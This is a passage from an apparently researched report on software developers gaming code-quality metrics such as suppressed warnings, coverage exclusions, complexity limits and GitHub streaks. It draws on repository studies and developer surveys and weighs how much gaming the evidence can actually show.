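The researchers also found about 1,600 developers who had set themselves a target by copying a template for a challenge to write code on 100 consecutive days. Many of those who reached 100 days stopped before 105, the bunching just past a threshold that one would expect from a pass-or-fail target. Many developers still reached the goal after the counters had gone, so a public display was not essential.

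Moldon and colleagues looked for contributions made only to keep the counter going by examining days on which a developer made exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to continue a streak. In streaks of at least 60 days, these made up 36% of days in the year before the change and 32% in the year after. Near the end of such streaks, the share was over 40% before the change and about 36% after. If similar developers kept long streaks in both years, the counter explains about one in nine of the single-contribution days before the change.

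Even these extra contributions may not have been padding, because the researchers counted contributions without judging their content. A developer who wants to save a streak might fix a real fault. The researchers believe such contributions were not very productive, but they call this speculation. However, they excluded anyone with more than 100 impossible dates in their history, partly to filter out people who might have faked their activity, so the most blatant gaming may be missing from the data.

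The evidence on weekend work is weaker. In models of the weeks just before and after the change, the weekend share of activity fell by an estimated 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on how many weeks were included. Over a full year, the share fell only from 21.88% to 21.79%. When the researchers pretended that the change had happened in other weeks, no earlier week showed a drop as large as the real one, but some weeks in September and October came close.

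Moldon and colleagues also argue that developers copied their friends' streaks. Before the change, 25.3% of developers who had ever kept a streak of 32 days or more were connected to another such developer. A year later the figure was 11.2%, but the later network counted only streaks from the previous 12 months. Long streaks had also become rarer, so fewer such pairs would exist even by chance. The first figure is about nine times what chance would produce and the second about ten times, so the drop does not show that copying declined. Another measure of similarity between connected developers did fall for long streaks, but not for streaks of eight days or more.

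GitHub's users were not taking part in an experiment, and some had a professional reason to care about the display, because employers sometimes look at profiles when hiring. A streak measures regular activity, not code quality. The study shows that developers will change their work schedules, and sometimes make a token contribution, to raise a number that carries no official reward.

### The case for targets

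Programmers often put off what they know is good practice because other work seems more urgent. A target gives them a reason to do it now. Prause and Jarke argue that this matters particularly for readable code, because its author does the extra work and colleagues get most of the benefit. Their teams removed nearly all their style findings within weeks, which might have taken much longer if a manager had only asked. Team A, the only one they followed after its reward period, kept most of the improvement.

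*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's system for measuring how well its software teams work. In late 2025, the leaders of one Microsoft organisation with thousands of developers set a target for focus time, the hours free for uninterrupted work. The target was at least 25 hours a week for the 20% of developers who had the least. Within eight weeks, average focus time per developer rose by 2.1 hours, twice the rise in a control group. "Bad developer days", on which problems such as failed builds and interruptions pass a set level, fell by 25%.

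A day can count as bad partly because it lacked focus time, so the two results overlap. Houck and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in bad days to the extra focus time itself. They think the rest came from teams using the time to reduce technical debt, but they don't report a measurement of that debt.

A target is most likely to help when meeting it is nearly the same as doing the job properly. An indentation rule exists to make indentation uniform, so a developer who runs an automatic formatter achieves the rule's purpose as well as the score. But a developer can raise a maintainability index as much by splitting code arbitrarily as by splitting it sensibly, so a higher score may not mean the code is easier to maintain.

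None of the classroom experiments measured maintainability directly by giving the finished code to new programmers and timing their changes. The projects were small, and those at Valladolid were designed to need only 300 to 400 lines. The projects also started from scratch, so developers had no awkward old files to exclude from measurement.

The rewards were also small, and the experiments were short. A third of a grade matters to a student, but much less than a salary or a job matters to an employee. Higher stakes could increase both honest effort and gaming, and these experiments can't show which would grow faster. Team B had under five weeks to learn how its score worked. Employees who face the same quality gate on every change for years have far more time to discover shortcuts and share them with colleagues.

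### Metrics that help even when people game them

Houck and colleagues propose choosing metrics for which the shortcuts people take to improve their numbers are themselves useful, an idea they call "gaming alignment". Most advice on gaming is about preventing it. Their example is the time a new employee takes to submit a first pull request. A Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers deliberately gamed this metric by giving newcomers a trivial first change to make.

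The time to the first pull request improved by 30%. More surprisingly, these newcomers submitted 23% more pull requests over their first twelve months than a control group did. Participants said in interviews that the code in the first change hardly mattered, but that to submit anything they had to set up their computers, learn the team's tools and find out how its reviews worked.

Under a strict definition this was not gaming, because the trivial change did help newcomers become able to contribute sooner, which is what the metric stands for. The managers had found an easy way to improve the number, and it happened to include most of the useful work.

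The evidence for a lasting benefit is thin. Houck and colleagues do not say how many newcomers took part or how the organisation chose the control group. They also measure the benefit in pull requests, although they warn elsewhere against treating activity as an outcome. They note that in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per Microsoft developer rose by more than 20% while 78% of developers reported burnout. People whose first pull request was tiny might have learned to submit their work in smaller pieces, which would raise the count even if they did no more work.

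Still, the idea offers a way to judge a code-quality metric by what a developer must do even when taking the easiest route to a better number. Coverage does fairly well because even a test that checks nothing has to run the code, so it can reveal a crash, and another developer can add a proper check later. Someone who splits a complex function has to read at least part of it, although the result may be worse than the original. By contrast, a developer can suppress a whole class of findings with one configuration entry, or pad a project to lower its debt ratio, without learning anything about the code.

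Even coverage differs from the first pull request, because a quality gate applies to every change. A newcomer sets up a computer and learns the review process only once, so one trivial change can provide most of the benefit. Writing a first empty test may likewise teach a developer how the test system works, but the hundredth mainly adds code for somebody to maintain.

Houck and colleagues advise organisations to choose another metric if the current one "can only be improved by doing the wrong thing". This advice does not cover most code-quality metrics, which developers can improve honestly but can usually game with less work.

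One of EngThrive's main quality metrics divides the number of completed pull requests by the number of incidents, such as failures in a live service, and treats a higher result as better. A team with 20 pull requests for every incident could reach 40 by splitting each change in two or by recording only half of its incidents, neither of which would make the software more reliable.

Microsoft has two safeguards. First, Houck and colleagues count a metric as improved only if the system's other measures of speed, ease and quality hold steady or improve. This may not catch a team that splits its changes, because smaller pull requests can also pass through review faster. Second, Microsoft does not use these metrics to rank or appraise individual engineers, which gives each developer less reason to game them.

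## Traces of gaming in code repositories

Suppression, scope exclusion and relabelling usually leave a record in the code, in a settings file or on the analyzer's server. Researchers can count these records in hundreds of working projects, whose developers were not in an experiment or working for a course grade.

### How researchers count, and what they miss

Researchers usually find suppressions in source code with a text search. In Python projects that use the analyzer Pylint, for example, they look for comments that begin "pylint: disable". A similar search finds coverage exclusions. Coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, ignores any line with the comment "pragma: no cover". If that line opens an "if" block or a function, the tool also ignores everything inside it. To find issues that developers closed without changing the code, researchers download each issue's status from the team's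 SonarQube server.

Because these records rarely include a motive, some researchers also read a sample of the code and judge whether each warning was correct. This can show that a developer left a real problem in place, but not whether they did so to improve a metric, because they were short of time, or because they misunderstood the warning.

### Suppressed warnings in Java projects

Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, studied suppressed warnings from FindBugs and its successor SpotBugs, two static analyzers for Java. They searched 12,720 open-source projects, starting with those that most resembled the work of large organisations, and found 1,425 whose build files mentioned either tool. Of these, 168 had a filter file that silenced at least one kind of warning, and 91 had suppression annotations in the code. Because 20 projects had both, about five in six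 of the 1,425 had no suppressions of either kind.

A single filter rule can silence many kinds of warning, so the researchers split each rule into the separate bug patterns it covered. This gave 8,298 suppressed patterns in filter files and 2,943 in annotations. Two of the researchers read the code for samples of 368 and 340 of these and classified them independently. They initially agreed on 84% of the filter-file cases and 91% of the annotations, and then discussed the rest.

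| What the developer suppressed | Filter files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| A real problem that was easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
| A real problem that needed major rework | 13% | 6% |
| A warning based on a wrong assumption | 40% | 34% |
| A warning about test code | 7% | 16% |
| A warning about code outside the proper scope of the analysis | 21% | 11% |
| A false positive | 5% | 4% |

Real problems that developers left unfixed therefore made up 27% of the filter-file sample and 34% of the annotations. Liargkovas and colleagues call the next three groups "unactionable", meaning that the warning was correct but the code did not need to change. These groups made up 68% of the filter-file sample and 61% of the annotations. Many of the warnings concerned automatically generated files or tests, which developers could have excluded from the analysis from the start.

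Suppressions of easily fixed problems are the most suspicious, because adding an annotation may take less time than even a small repair. Liargkovas and colleagues, who did not ask the developers for their reasons, suggest that these suppressions might reflect procrastination or disregard for quality, but that some might serve as reminders to fix the problem later.

Separating real problems from wrong assumptions also takes judgement. The researchers classed a warning as a wrong assumption if the suggested fix was too elaborate to justify the effort, and a stricter reader might count some of these as real problems. Because one rule can produce many patterns, the 368 filter-file cases may represent far fewer separate decisions.

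### Suppressed warnings in Python projects

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that used Pylint. They found 7,357 in 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, while one project, Salt, had 3,200. More than a third of the comments silenced warnings about conventions such as naming, and 6% silenced warnings about complexity. The researchers did not count warnings that teams had filtered out in settings files, although 26 of the projects used such filters.

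In ten of the projects, they also tracked the number of suppressions over time. It generally rose as the project developed, with occasional sudden jumps. These usually came when a team worked through its warnings, fixing some and suppressing the rest. In one project, developers added 55 suppressions in a single commit. A team rushing to pass a new quality gate could produce the same jump as one doing an honest clean-up.

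Half of the suppressions in these ten projects (952 of 1,873) no longer hid any warning. A developer might, for example, rename a badly named class but forget to delete the comment that silenced the warning. In 99 cases, the comment used a warning's old name, which Pylint's developers had since changed. A raw count of suppressions therefore includes many comments that no longer affect any metric, although some may once have hidden a real problem.

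Suppressions can also hide more warnings than developers intended. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later began to hide additional warnings, at least 184 in total. One comment near the top of a file hid three warnings at first and later another 56, all hundreds of lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the extra warnings appeared when someone other than the person who had added the suppression edited the file. The reported number of warnings was then too low, although nobody had decided to hide the new ones.

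To learn why developers suppress warnings, the researchers read commits whose messages contained "lint", a common term for this kind of checking. They also wrote to 35 developers, 11 of whom replied, and added reports from student projects in Java and JavaScript. Across all three languages, 34.4% of the suppressed warnings were false positives, 26.8% were suppressed because of deliberate decisions by developers, and 21.1% came from badly configured analyzers.

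More than half of these cases came from the students, who had been told in their course to fix every warning they could not justify leaving. The Python figures better reflect what working developers do. Of 206 suppressed Python warnings, about 35% conflicted with a project's own coding conventions and 31% were false positives. Another 13% were not worth the effort to fix, and the researchers could not find a reason for 11%.

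The share of false positives looks very different from the 4–5% in the Java study, but much of the gap probably comes from how the studies define false positives. Liargkovas and colleagues counted wrong assumptions separately, and the two groups together made up 45% of their filter-file sample and 38% of their annotations.

The Python sample may understate gaming, because the researchers looked for commits in which developers were likely to explain themselves. Someone who silences a correct warning just to pass a gate has little reason to mention it in the commit message.

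The student projects also show how hard it can be to judge a change of settings. Their analyzer reported any function with a cyclomatic complexity above 4, and Hu and colleagues suggest raising the limit to, say, 10. A team gaming the metric might do the same, because it would remove findings without changing any code. Yet it would be a sensible correction, since McCabe himself regarded a complexity of 1 to 10 as simple and low-risk, according to *Clean Code In Practice* (2025).

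### Issues that developers closed without a fix

*Automatically Fixing Static Analysis Tools Violations* (Marcilio, 2019) covers 421,976 SonarQube issues in 246 Java projects at two open-source foundations and two Brazilian government bodies. Developers had fixed 9% of the issues and marked 3% as false positives or as "won't fix", the older name for "accepted". The rest were still open.

| Organisation | Open | Fixed | Marked false positive or won't-fix | Marked issues as a share of all closed issues |
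|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation | 136,235 | 16,731 | 10,168 | 38% |
| Eclipse Foundation | 29,547 | 6,993 | 952 | 12% |
| Federal Court of Accounts | 165,304 | 10,021 | 467 | 4% |
| Federal Police | 42,327 | 3,229 | 2 | 0.1% |

Both government bodies enforced SonarQube's quality checks, yet they have by far the lowest shares of marked issues. The Federal Police, which outsources most of its development, has only two in 57 projects. If developers commonly changed the status of issues to pass such checks, one would expect the government bodies to have the highest shares.

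However, more than 90% of the issues at both government bodies were still open, so the checks can't have required teams to clear everything that SonarQube reported. Managers may also have restricted who could change an issue's status, and developers could have hidden warnings with suppression comments or other methods that the data don't cover. To remove toy and inactive projects, Marcilio also dropped every project without a fixed Java issue, including 157 at the Court of Accounts and 62 at the Federal Police. This would have excluded any team that cleared its issues only by changing their status.

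SonarQube can also mark an issue "fixed" when nobody has repaired the code. It closes an issue automatically once it no longer finds the violation, so a developer who deletes a useful function can leave the same record as one who repairs it. Two Apache projects recorded 10,688 fixed issues, almost two-thirds of the Apache Software Foundation's total, on 22 project-days. The developers may have used automatic tools or deleted old code.

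Teams can also avoid findings by changing the rules. Eclipse had switched off SonarQube's rule against unused imports, one of the ten rules whose violations developers fixed most often across the four organisations. Eclipse's projects therefore had no unused-import issues to fix, suppress or mark. A team could switch off the rule to improve its score, or because its programming environment already removes unused imports.

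SonarSource (branded as Sonar) gives a much larger but less detailed figure. In 2025 it received user feedback on more than 137 million issues and calculated a false-positive rate of 3.2%, or about 4.4 million issues. The company uses this figure to advertise its analyzer's accuracy. If the rate is based on users' own labels, users dishonestly marked at most 3.2% of these issues as false positives. The rate provides no information about issues that users accepted without fixing.

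### Code that developers exclude from coverage

Hora (2023), in *Excluding code from test coverage*, found that more than a third of the popular Python projects studied excluded some code from their coverage figures. Wilson (2021), in *What Code is Deliberately Excluded From Test Coverage, and Why?*, summarises Hora's earlier conference paper, which found that 20 of 55 projects excluded code, in 534 places altogether. Conditional statements made up 42% of the excluded code, and exception handling, which deals with errors while a program runs, made up 29%.

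Hora searched commit messages and code comments for developers' reasons for excluding code from coverage. The most common was that the code was already untested (22%), followed by code that was low-level (20%) or complex (15%). Developers who give the first reason come close to admitting that they are gaming the metric, because coverage is meant to reveal untested code. Complexity is also a doubtful reason, since complex code generally needs more testing. But some code may be untested because it can't run on the test machine, such as code for another operating system.

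In three-quarters of cases, the developer excluded the code from coverage when first writing it. In the rest, a developer added the exclusion later, typically after 24 days. This timing is weak evidence of motive. A developer who excludes code from the start isn't reacting to a bad coverage report, but may still be trying to pass a gate that checks only new code.

Batchelder's *Finding unneeded pragmas* separates exclusions that mean "this will never happen" from those that mean "don't care". Batchelder excludes functions that only produce debugging text, for example, because it doesn't matter whether the tests run them. The post describes a program that lists excluded lines that ran anyway. The list can expose mistaken claims that code never runs, but it can't show whether somebody excluded code to reach a target.

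A manager could limit the effect of exclusions by reporting coverage with and without them. A large gap between the two figures would show where to look for gaming, though it would not prove it.

### Functions just below a limit

A complexity limit might cause functions to bunch just below it, much as many GitHub users stopped their streaks soon after reaching 100 days. No published study appears to have tested whether this happens with limits on complexity or function length. Research on these limits is mostly about where to set them. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022), for example, used 49 projects to derive a maximum of 24 lines per method.

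To test for bunching, researchers would estimate how many functions there would be at each level of complexity without a limit, then compare the estimates with the actual counts. For example, a group of projects with a limit of 10 might have 500 functions with a complexity of 8 and 400 with a complexity of 9. If the decline continued at the same rate, there would be 320 functions at 10 and 256 at 11. If there were actually 380 and 196, about 60 functions would seem to have moved from 11 to 10, just within the limit. Projects with a limit of 15 should show no such excess at 10.

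The test would need a lot of code, because most functions are far below a typical complexity limit. *Clean Code In Practice* found that the complexity of C functions was mostly between 1 and 6 in code from Apache and Microsoft, and between 1 and 11 in code from Google.

Looking for a cluster of functions just below a complexity limit would also miss some kinds of gaming. If a developer cuts a function with a complexity of 24 in half to meet a limit of 20, each half has a complexity of about 12 or 13, well below the limit. Splitting could therefore leave fewer functions than expected above the limit without creating a cluster just below it. Suppressing the warning would leave the function's complexity above the limit. Even where a cluster did appear, it would show only that developers responded to the limit, perhaps by improving the code. To identify gaming, researchers would need to follow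 individual functions through the version history, find the edits that brought them under the limit, and judge whether those edits made the code clearer.

The nearest evidence comes from *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (2022), which followed a company team that limited the complexity of each class. In the three services studied, 96% to 100% of methods were also no longer than 24 lines. One engineer said that every piece of code was affected because "we know what the limit is and what goes into that limit". The engineers hardly ever reorganised code already under the limit, and saw no point in improving even a large method if its class complied. The limit determined where the team stopped improving code, though this is neglect rather than gaming.

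### When honest improvements do not register

*Improving Code*, a 2018 paper by Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota, looked for changes that developers said had improved the code and checked whether the metrics had improved too. The usual approach is to start with a better score and ask whether the code is better.

The researchers searched the messages of more than 300 million GitHub commits for "cohesion", "coupling", "complexity" or "readability". Cohesion is how well the parts of a class belong together, and coupling is how strongly classes depend on one another. Filtering and manual checks left 1,282 commits from 986 Java systems. The researchers then calculated one or two standard metrics for each quality, before and after each commit.

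Most of the modified classes did not improve on the relevant metric. The two cohesion metrics improved in 26% and 40% of classes, the two readability metrics in 28% and 38%, and the two coupling metrics in 16% and 22%. Measured complexity fell in only 13% of the classes changed by commits meant to reduce it.

One developer split up an 834-line method that handled many kinds of program statement, moving the code for each kind into one of 42 new methods. Pantiuchina and colleagues judged that this probably made the code easier to read and reuse. But their complexity metric, which adds up the cyclomatic complexity of every method in a class, rose from 25 to 173. Every method starts with a complexity of one, so the new methods explain 42 points of the increase. The other 106 must come from further changes in the same commit or from a measurement error. A metric that averages complexity across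 methods, such as the maintainability index, could have improved after the same edit.

In another commit, a developer replaced unexplained zeros with a constant whose name indicated left alignment. Neither readability metric changed, because neither takes account of unexplained numbers.

The low percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Each commit could change up to five Java files, and some of the classes may have needed only a small adjustment to fit the one the developer was improving. Some developers may also have misjudged the benefit of their work. Three of the metrics, one each for cohesion, coupling and readability, changed more favorably in these commits than in 300 ordinary ones, although the differences were small. The complexity metric changed less favorably in commits meant to reduce complexity than in the ordinary ones.

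This makes honest work an unreliable way for a developer to meet a target. At a rate of 13%, a developer would have to simplify nearly eight classes, on average, to lower the complexity score of one, and some scores might rise. Suppressing a complexity warning removes it from the report every time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, most of the benefit of the honest work is in the part of the job that the employer can't measure.

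A developer who knows the formula could do better than 13%, because most developers in the study were probably not trying to lower the metric. Pantiuchina and colleagues found that the metric did register the removal of unnecessary "if" statements. A target for the metric would therefore encourage developers to make this kind of change, even when reorganising a long method was more urgent. The problem is smaller when the target is a count of warnings, since fixing a fault normally removes its warning.

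### How much suppression could be gaming

In the Java study, the obvious candidates for gaming are suppressions of real problems that developers left unfixed. These made up 27% of the filter-file sample and 34% of the annotations. In the Python study, the candidates are warnings that developers thought not worth the effort and warnings suppressed for no known reason, which together made up about 24% of the total. A reasonable upper estimate for gaming is therefore a quarter to a third of suppressions in projects like these.

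The true share could be far lower. Developers also postpone repairs because a release is due or the faulty code rarely runs, and a suppression can be an honest record of that decision. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should not feel bad about using suppressions, which seems fair for most of the cases they examined. They also found that developers had fixed the underlying problem in 5 of the 23 commits that removed suppressions.

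Open-source projects are a weak test of gaming because their developers often have no target to meet. Many are volunteers, and few have a manager who would reward them for fewer static-analysis findings. According to *Sorald* (2021), a paper on a tool that repairs SonarQube violations, developers are unlikely to have strict policies on using static analyzers. Marcilio surveyed 18 developers from four organisations, and half said they never or rarely postponed a release because of reported issues.

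Coverage targets seem equally weak. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) obtained coverage figures for 310 projects and rated testing in 68.4% of them as low or very low. A project that openly reports such low figures has little reason to exclude awkward code from measurement.

Gaming could be more common in companies than these studies suggest, since a bonus or an appraisal may depend on the score. Developers may also hesitate to leave a dishonest suppression in open-source code, where strangers and future employers can find it. But companies can check their code more strictly, and the Brazilian figures suggest that enforcement does not always lead to more relabelling.

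A stronger test would follow the same company teams before and after a quality gate began to block their changes. Researchers could count suppressions per reported warning, so that a stricter analyzer would not distort the result. Reviewers who did not know which period each case came from could then judge whether a sample of the suppressed warnings pointed to real problems. If a larger share did after the gate took effect, the gate would be the likely cause.

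Better records of suppressions would help. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced changes to its C++ analyzer that make it easier to track suppressions and developers' justifications for them. A proposal quoted by Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, would have the Java compiler warn about suppressions that hide no warnings, which would remove one source of error from suppression counts. Required justifications can become a formality, though, if developers learn that "false positive" is always accepted.

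## Surveys and interviews with developers and managers

Researchers can ask developers why they suppressed a warning or split a function, which a code repository seldom shows. Few have asked about gaming directly. Most surveys on software metrics cover which metrics teams use and whether people find them helpful, so gaming comes up only when a respondent mentions it.

### Which metrics teams use and what they gain

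Cernău, Dioșan and Șerban (2025), in *Challenges in Software Metrics Adoption*, surveyed 40 people from software teams in Cluj-Napoca, a centre of Romania's technology industry. Most were engineers, and 65% had more than seven years' experience. Of the 40, 28 had used metrics on at least one project. The researchers counted a respondent again for each size of project (small, medium or large), so their totals exceed the number of people. The highest count for any one project size gives a minimum number of users:

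| Metric | Minimum number of users (out of 28) |
|---|---|
| Code coverage | 19 |
| Code duplication | 15 |
| Technical debt | 14 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 13 |
| Lines of code | 10 |
| Maintainability index | 6 |

The researchers recruited through their own contacts and invited people who knew about metrics, so software teams in general probably use them less.

Many users said the tools took a lot of work to set up. The 12 non-users could give several reasons, and the published percentages fit a total of 27 answers: nine for lack of awareness, nine for lack of time or other priorities, five for lack of tools or difficulty using metrics, and only four saying that the organisation discouraged metrics or that metrics seemed worthless. None of the reasons concerned gaming.

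Users said that monitoring coverage had reduced defects and that metrics made problem areas easier to find. One claimed an average performance improvement of more than 40%. The researchers did not check these respondents' estimates against project data.

*Using Metrics in Agile and Lean Software Development* (Kupiainen, Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2015) reviews 30 studies of teams that work in short cycles with frequent releases, and finds many reported benefits of metrics. A company called Systematic put a display next to the coffee machine showing how long its developers took to repair a broken build (code that fails its automatic checks). Developers began to discuss the delays and then fixed builds faster. At T-Systems, violations of static-analysis rules could break the build, so developers dealt with them immediately.

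Mamdas, an Israeli Air Force IT department, tracked its number of passing tests. When the number stopped rising, the team realised that it had relied on one tester, who was now busy with another project. The other members then started learning to write tests. The metric gave the team useful information, whether or not anyone had a target to meet.

Only one of the 30 studies looked at test coverage or static-analysis violations, and only one looked at technical debt. The review is mainly about planning and progress, so it offers little evidence on code-quality metrics. Some of the reported benefits could come from gaming. For example, a developer can get a failing build to pass by suppressing the warning that broke it, and Kupiainen and colleagues do not separate such cases from real repairs.

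Developers and managers also differ on who benefits from metrics programmes. In *The Precursor to an Industrial Software Metrics Program*, Parkinson, Counsell and colleagues (2008) surveyed the IT department of a large British company about its past metrics programmes. Of the 72 staff, 39 replied, including 28 developers. Among the developers, 82% thought project managers benefited from such programmes, but only 39% thought developers did. All the managers thought managers benefited, and nearly as many thought developers did too.

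### Fear of misuse

Four questions about gaming are easy to confuse: whether people fear that managers will misuse a metric, expect others to game it, have seen someone game it, or have gamed it themselves. The answers can differ widely. For example, a developer may fear an unfair appraisal without knowing anyone who games metrics, and someone who writes empty tests every week may have no such fear.

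Researchers have asked about fear of being evaluated more often than about gaming. Harness (2026), a company that sells a platform for building and releasing software, commissioned a survey of 700 engineering practitioners and managers at large companies in five countries. Of those surveyed, 54% feared individual appraisals based on AI data, and 46% were concerned about privacy or surveillance. Only 4% of practitioners had no concerns about how their employer might use AI productivity data to evaluate them, compared with 15% of managers. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* attributes the 54% to developers, but the sample included managers, and Harness's announcement doesn't give separate figures for practitioners and managers on this answer.

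Harness has a commercial interest in these results because it advises companies to measure more aspects of AI-assisted work and sells software to do so. Respondents may also have agreed too readily with the survey's statements. 89% thought their metrics accurately reflected AI's impact, but 94% thought the same metrics left out key factors such as technical debt. If both figures describe the same group, at least 83% of it gave both answers.

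Even if developers do fear appraisal, their fear is not evidence of gaming. Nis Frome, an executive at Coderbyte, told IT Brew that an engineer can consume a lot of AI output without being productive. An honest developer therefore has good reason to fear an appraisal based on AI use. Fear might push some developers to improve their numbers by any means, but it might also deter others from gaming them.

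Umarji and Seaman surveyed managers and developers on six projects at a multinational corporation for *Gauging acceptance of software metrics* (2009). Managers underestimated how much developers feared adverse consequences and overestimated how confident developers were in reporting accurate measurements. A manager who makes both mistakes has little reason to check the figures. But managers also underestimated how useful developers thought the metrics were, so developers can fear a metric and still see its value.

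Some of the fear may come from not knowing what happens to the data. In the British company, all the IT managers knew how earlier programmes had used their data, but only 29% of project managers and 24% of developers did. Almost a third of the developers who had taken part in a programme did not know its objectives, so they had little basis for judging whether managers were collecting the figures to learn about the work or to assess the people doing it.

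Parkinson and colleagues also found that 32% of staff who knew the objectives of earlier programmes considered a metrics programme important or critical, compared with 13% of staff who did not know them. They infer that explaining the objectives wins support. However, the survey had so few respondents that the difference could be due to chance, and people who already liked metrics may have paid more attention to the explanations.

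Distrust of metrics is common. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025). A combined 66% either did not believe or were not sure that current metrics reflected their real contribution. That figure may come from far fewer than 24,534 people, because questions in JetBrains' *The State of Developer Experience and Developer Productivity*, which draws on the same survey and the previous year's, had between 146 and 6,144 responses each.

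Self-reports can overstate or understate fear. Developers who want less monitoring have a reason to exaggerate their worries to an outside pollster, but they may hide the same worries from their own employer. When a survey lists concerns to choose from, respondents can also easily tick one they had never thought about.

### Expecting others to game a metric

*Summarizing and Measuring Development Activity* (Treude, Figueira Filho and Kulesza, 2015) reports on a survey of GitHub users. Of the 2,000 people invited, 156 replied, and ten of them were later interviewed. Most respondents wrote software as part of their job. The survey included an open question on how they would design a metric to automatically measure a developer's monthly input and output.

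Without prompting, 43 respondents said such measurement was impossible, and 11 said people could game the measures. One of the 11 wrote that developers are "the most capable people on earth to game any system you create". Another blamed bonuses, saying employees do the wrong thing to earn them.

Treude and colleagues warn that these counts do not show how widespread an opinion is, because they did not ask every respondent about each topic. If they had asked all 156 respondents whether developers could game such a metric, far more than 11 might have said yes. But only 8% of the people they invited replied, and those with strong views on measurement were probably more likely to reply.

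The researchers also asked how well four metrics measured a developer's work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lines of code scored 2.1, the complexity of a developer's code 3.5, the number of bugs fixed 3.6 and a low number of bugs introduced 3.7. Developers with at least six years' experience gave significantly lower ratings to the first three. They rated complexity at 3.2, for example, while less experienced developers rated it at 3.7. They may have seen more gaming, more honest work that the metrics didn't capture, or both.

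Treude and colleagues suggest supplementing or replacing the numbers with automatic written summaries of what a developer did. They think these would be harder to game but did not test this. If the summaries drew on commit messages, a developer could make routine work sound impressive by writing grander messages.

Developers can also expect gaming simply because they know Goodhart's law. General complaints about a metric are even weaker evidence of gaming. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) reports a survey in which 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by counting tokens, the small units of text an AI model processes, and 57% considered this ineffective. Some of them may have been thinking of colleagues who inflate the count, but it would be a poor measure of value even if nobody did.

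### Seeing it happen

Umarji and Seaman's *Why do programmers avoid metrics?* (2008) draws on interviews with 12 members of the metrics team at a large multinational corporation with a thriving metrics programme. The interviewees reported resistance to the way the team collected and reported data, partly because some units had been independent businesses and still had their own procedures. They said some employees complied grudgingly, while others avoided the process through "scripting and gaming of metrics".

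Scripting probably means writing a small program to supply the required data. Developers could have done this to invent figures or just to save time, but their explanation is missing when the metrics team is the source. They might have said that a metric was wrong for their product, or that their old procedure gave better data.

A metrics team's job is to get people to use the metrics, so it has a reason to describe workarounds as resistance. It may also miss gaming that produces plausible figures, so its account could overstate or understate the problem. ISACA's *Understanding Software Metric Use* notes that managers, developers and metrics coordinators use metrics for different reasons, which suggests that they also see metrics differently, so one group cannot reliably speak for the others.

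Only one respondent in Cluj-Napoca brought up gaming, when asked whether misconceptions about metrics kept people from using them. This respondent thought the problem was the reverse, and that many teams reduce complexity "just to satisfy the numbers". The respondent argued that when the business rules are complicated, this tends to add unnecessary complexity and make the code harder to maintain.

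This remark clearly describes gaming a code-quality metric, and it matches the arithmetic of splitting. But the respondent did not name a team or describe a particular change, so the remark might reflect direct experience or general opinion. Cernău and colleagues did not ask the other users whether they had seen the same thing, so some may have seen it without mentioning it.

Kupiainen and colleagues devote one short paragraph to the negative effects of metrics, citing two of the 30 studies they reviewed. In one, managers excused developers from writing tests, and testers worked less thoroughly, to maintain the team's velocity, the amount of planned work it completed in each cycle. The team mostly neglected unmeasured work, with its managers' approval. The other study, from T-Systems, contains only a hint that developers may behave badly when managers treat broken builds as a performance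 indicator.

Both studies were experience reports by people involved in the projects, and they scored 3 and 0 on the review's 11-point checklist of research quality. A low score mainly means the writers did not follow a formal research method, and insiders may be best placed to notice gaming. But people who publish an account of their own metrics programme have little reason to dwell on how colleagues got around it, so two studies out of 30 is probably an underestimate.

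Asking people whether they have seen gaming can also exaggerate how many people do it. Suppose two members of a 50-person department write empty tests, and the other 48 see them in code review. Then 96% of the department could truthfully report having seen gaming, although only 4% had done it. Stories of gaming also spread to people who didn't witness it. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, for example, passes on reports of developers who ran AI agents on nonsense projects to raise their token counts.

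### Admitting to it

There appears to be no published survey of developers on whether they have gamed a code-quality metric. But pollsters have asked workers in general about pretending at work, mostly in connection with AI.

Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) covers a survey of 2,037 US workers for the software company WalkMe. Of those surveyed, 28.3% admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. Fewer workers may be doing these things, or fewer may be willing to admit it.

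Another survey, by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, came closer to asking about gaming. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* reports that one in six US workers said they lied about their AI use to meet expectations at work. BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* appears to report the same result, saying that 16% sometimes pretend to use AI. It adds that 22% felt pressure to use AI in ways that made them uneasy.

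Pretending to use a tool because an employer expects it resembles empty compliance. These results suggest that many workers will admit to mild pretence in a survey, so a similar question about code metrics should get some honest answers. The results do not show what share of developers would say yes, because most of the workers were probably not programmers and the questions were not about code.

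Surveys and interviews probably understate gaming, because admitting it is embarrassing and could be risky if an employer sees the answer. Some developers would also say no because they do not regard what they did as gaming. It would help with this to ask about specific acts, such as whether a developer had written a test in the past three months that checked nothing, just to reach a coverage target.

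A method called randomised response can reduce the fear of exposure. Each developer tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any particular yes means, but the researcher can still estimate the total:

True share = (share answering yes − 0.5) / 0.5

If 60% answer yes, about 20% have done it. The coin toss adds random error, so the survey needs more respondents than a direct question would. With 400 developers, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Researchers could also search the same organisation's code for tests that check nothing and compare what they find with the survey estimate.

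## First-hand accounts from software teams

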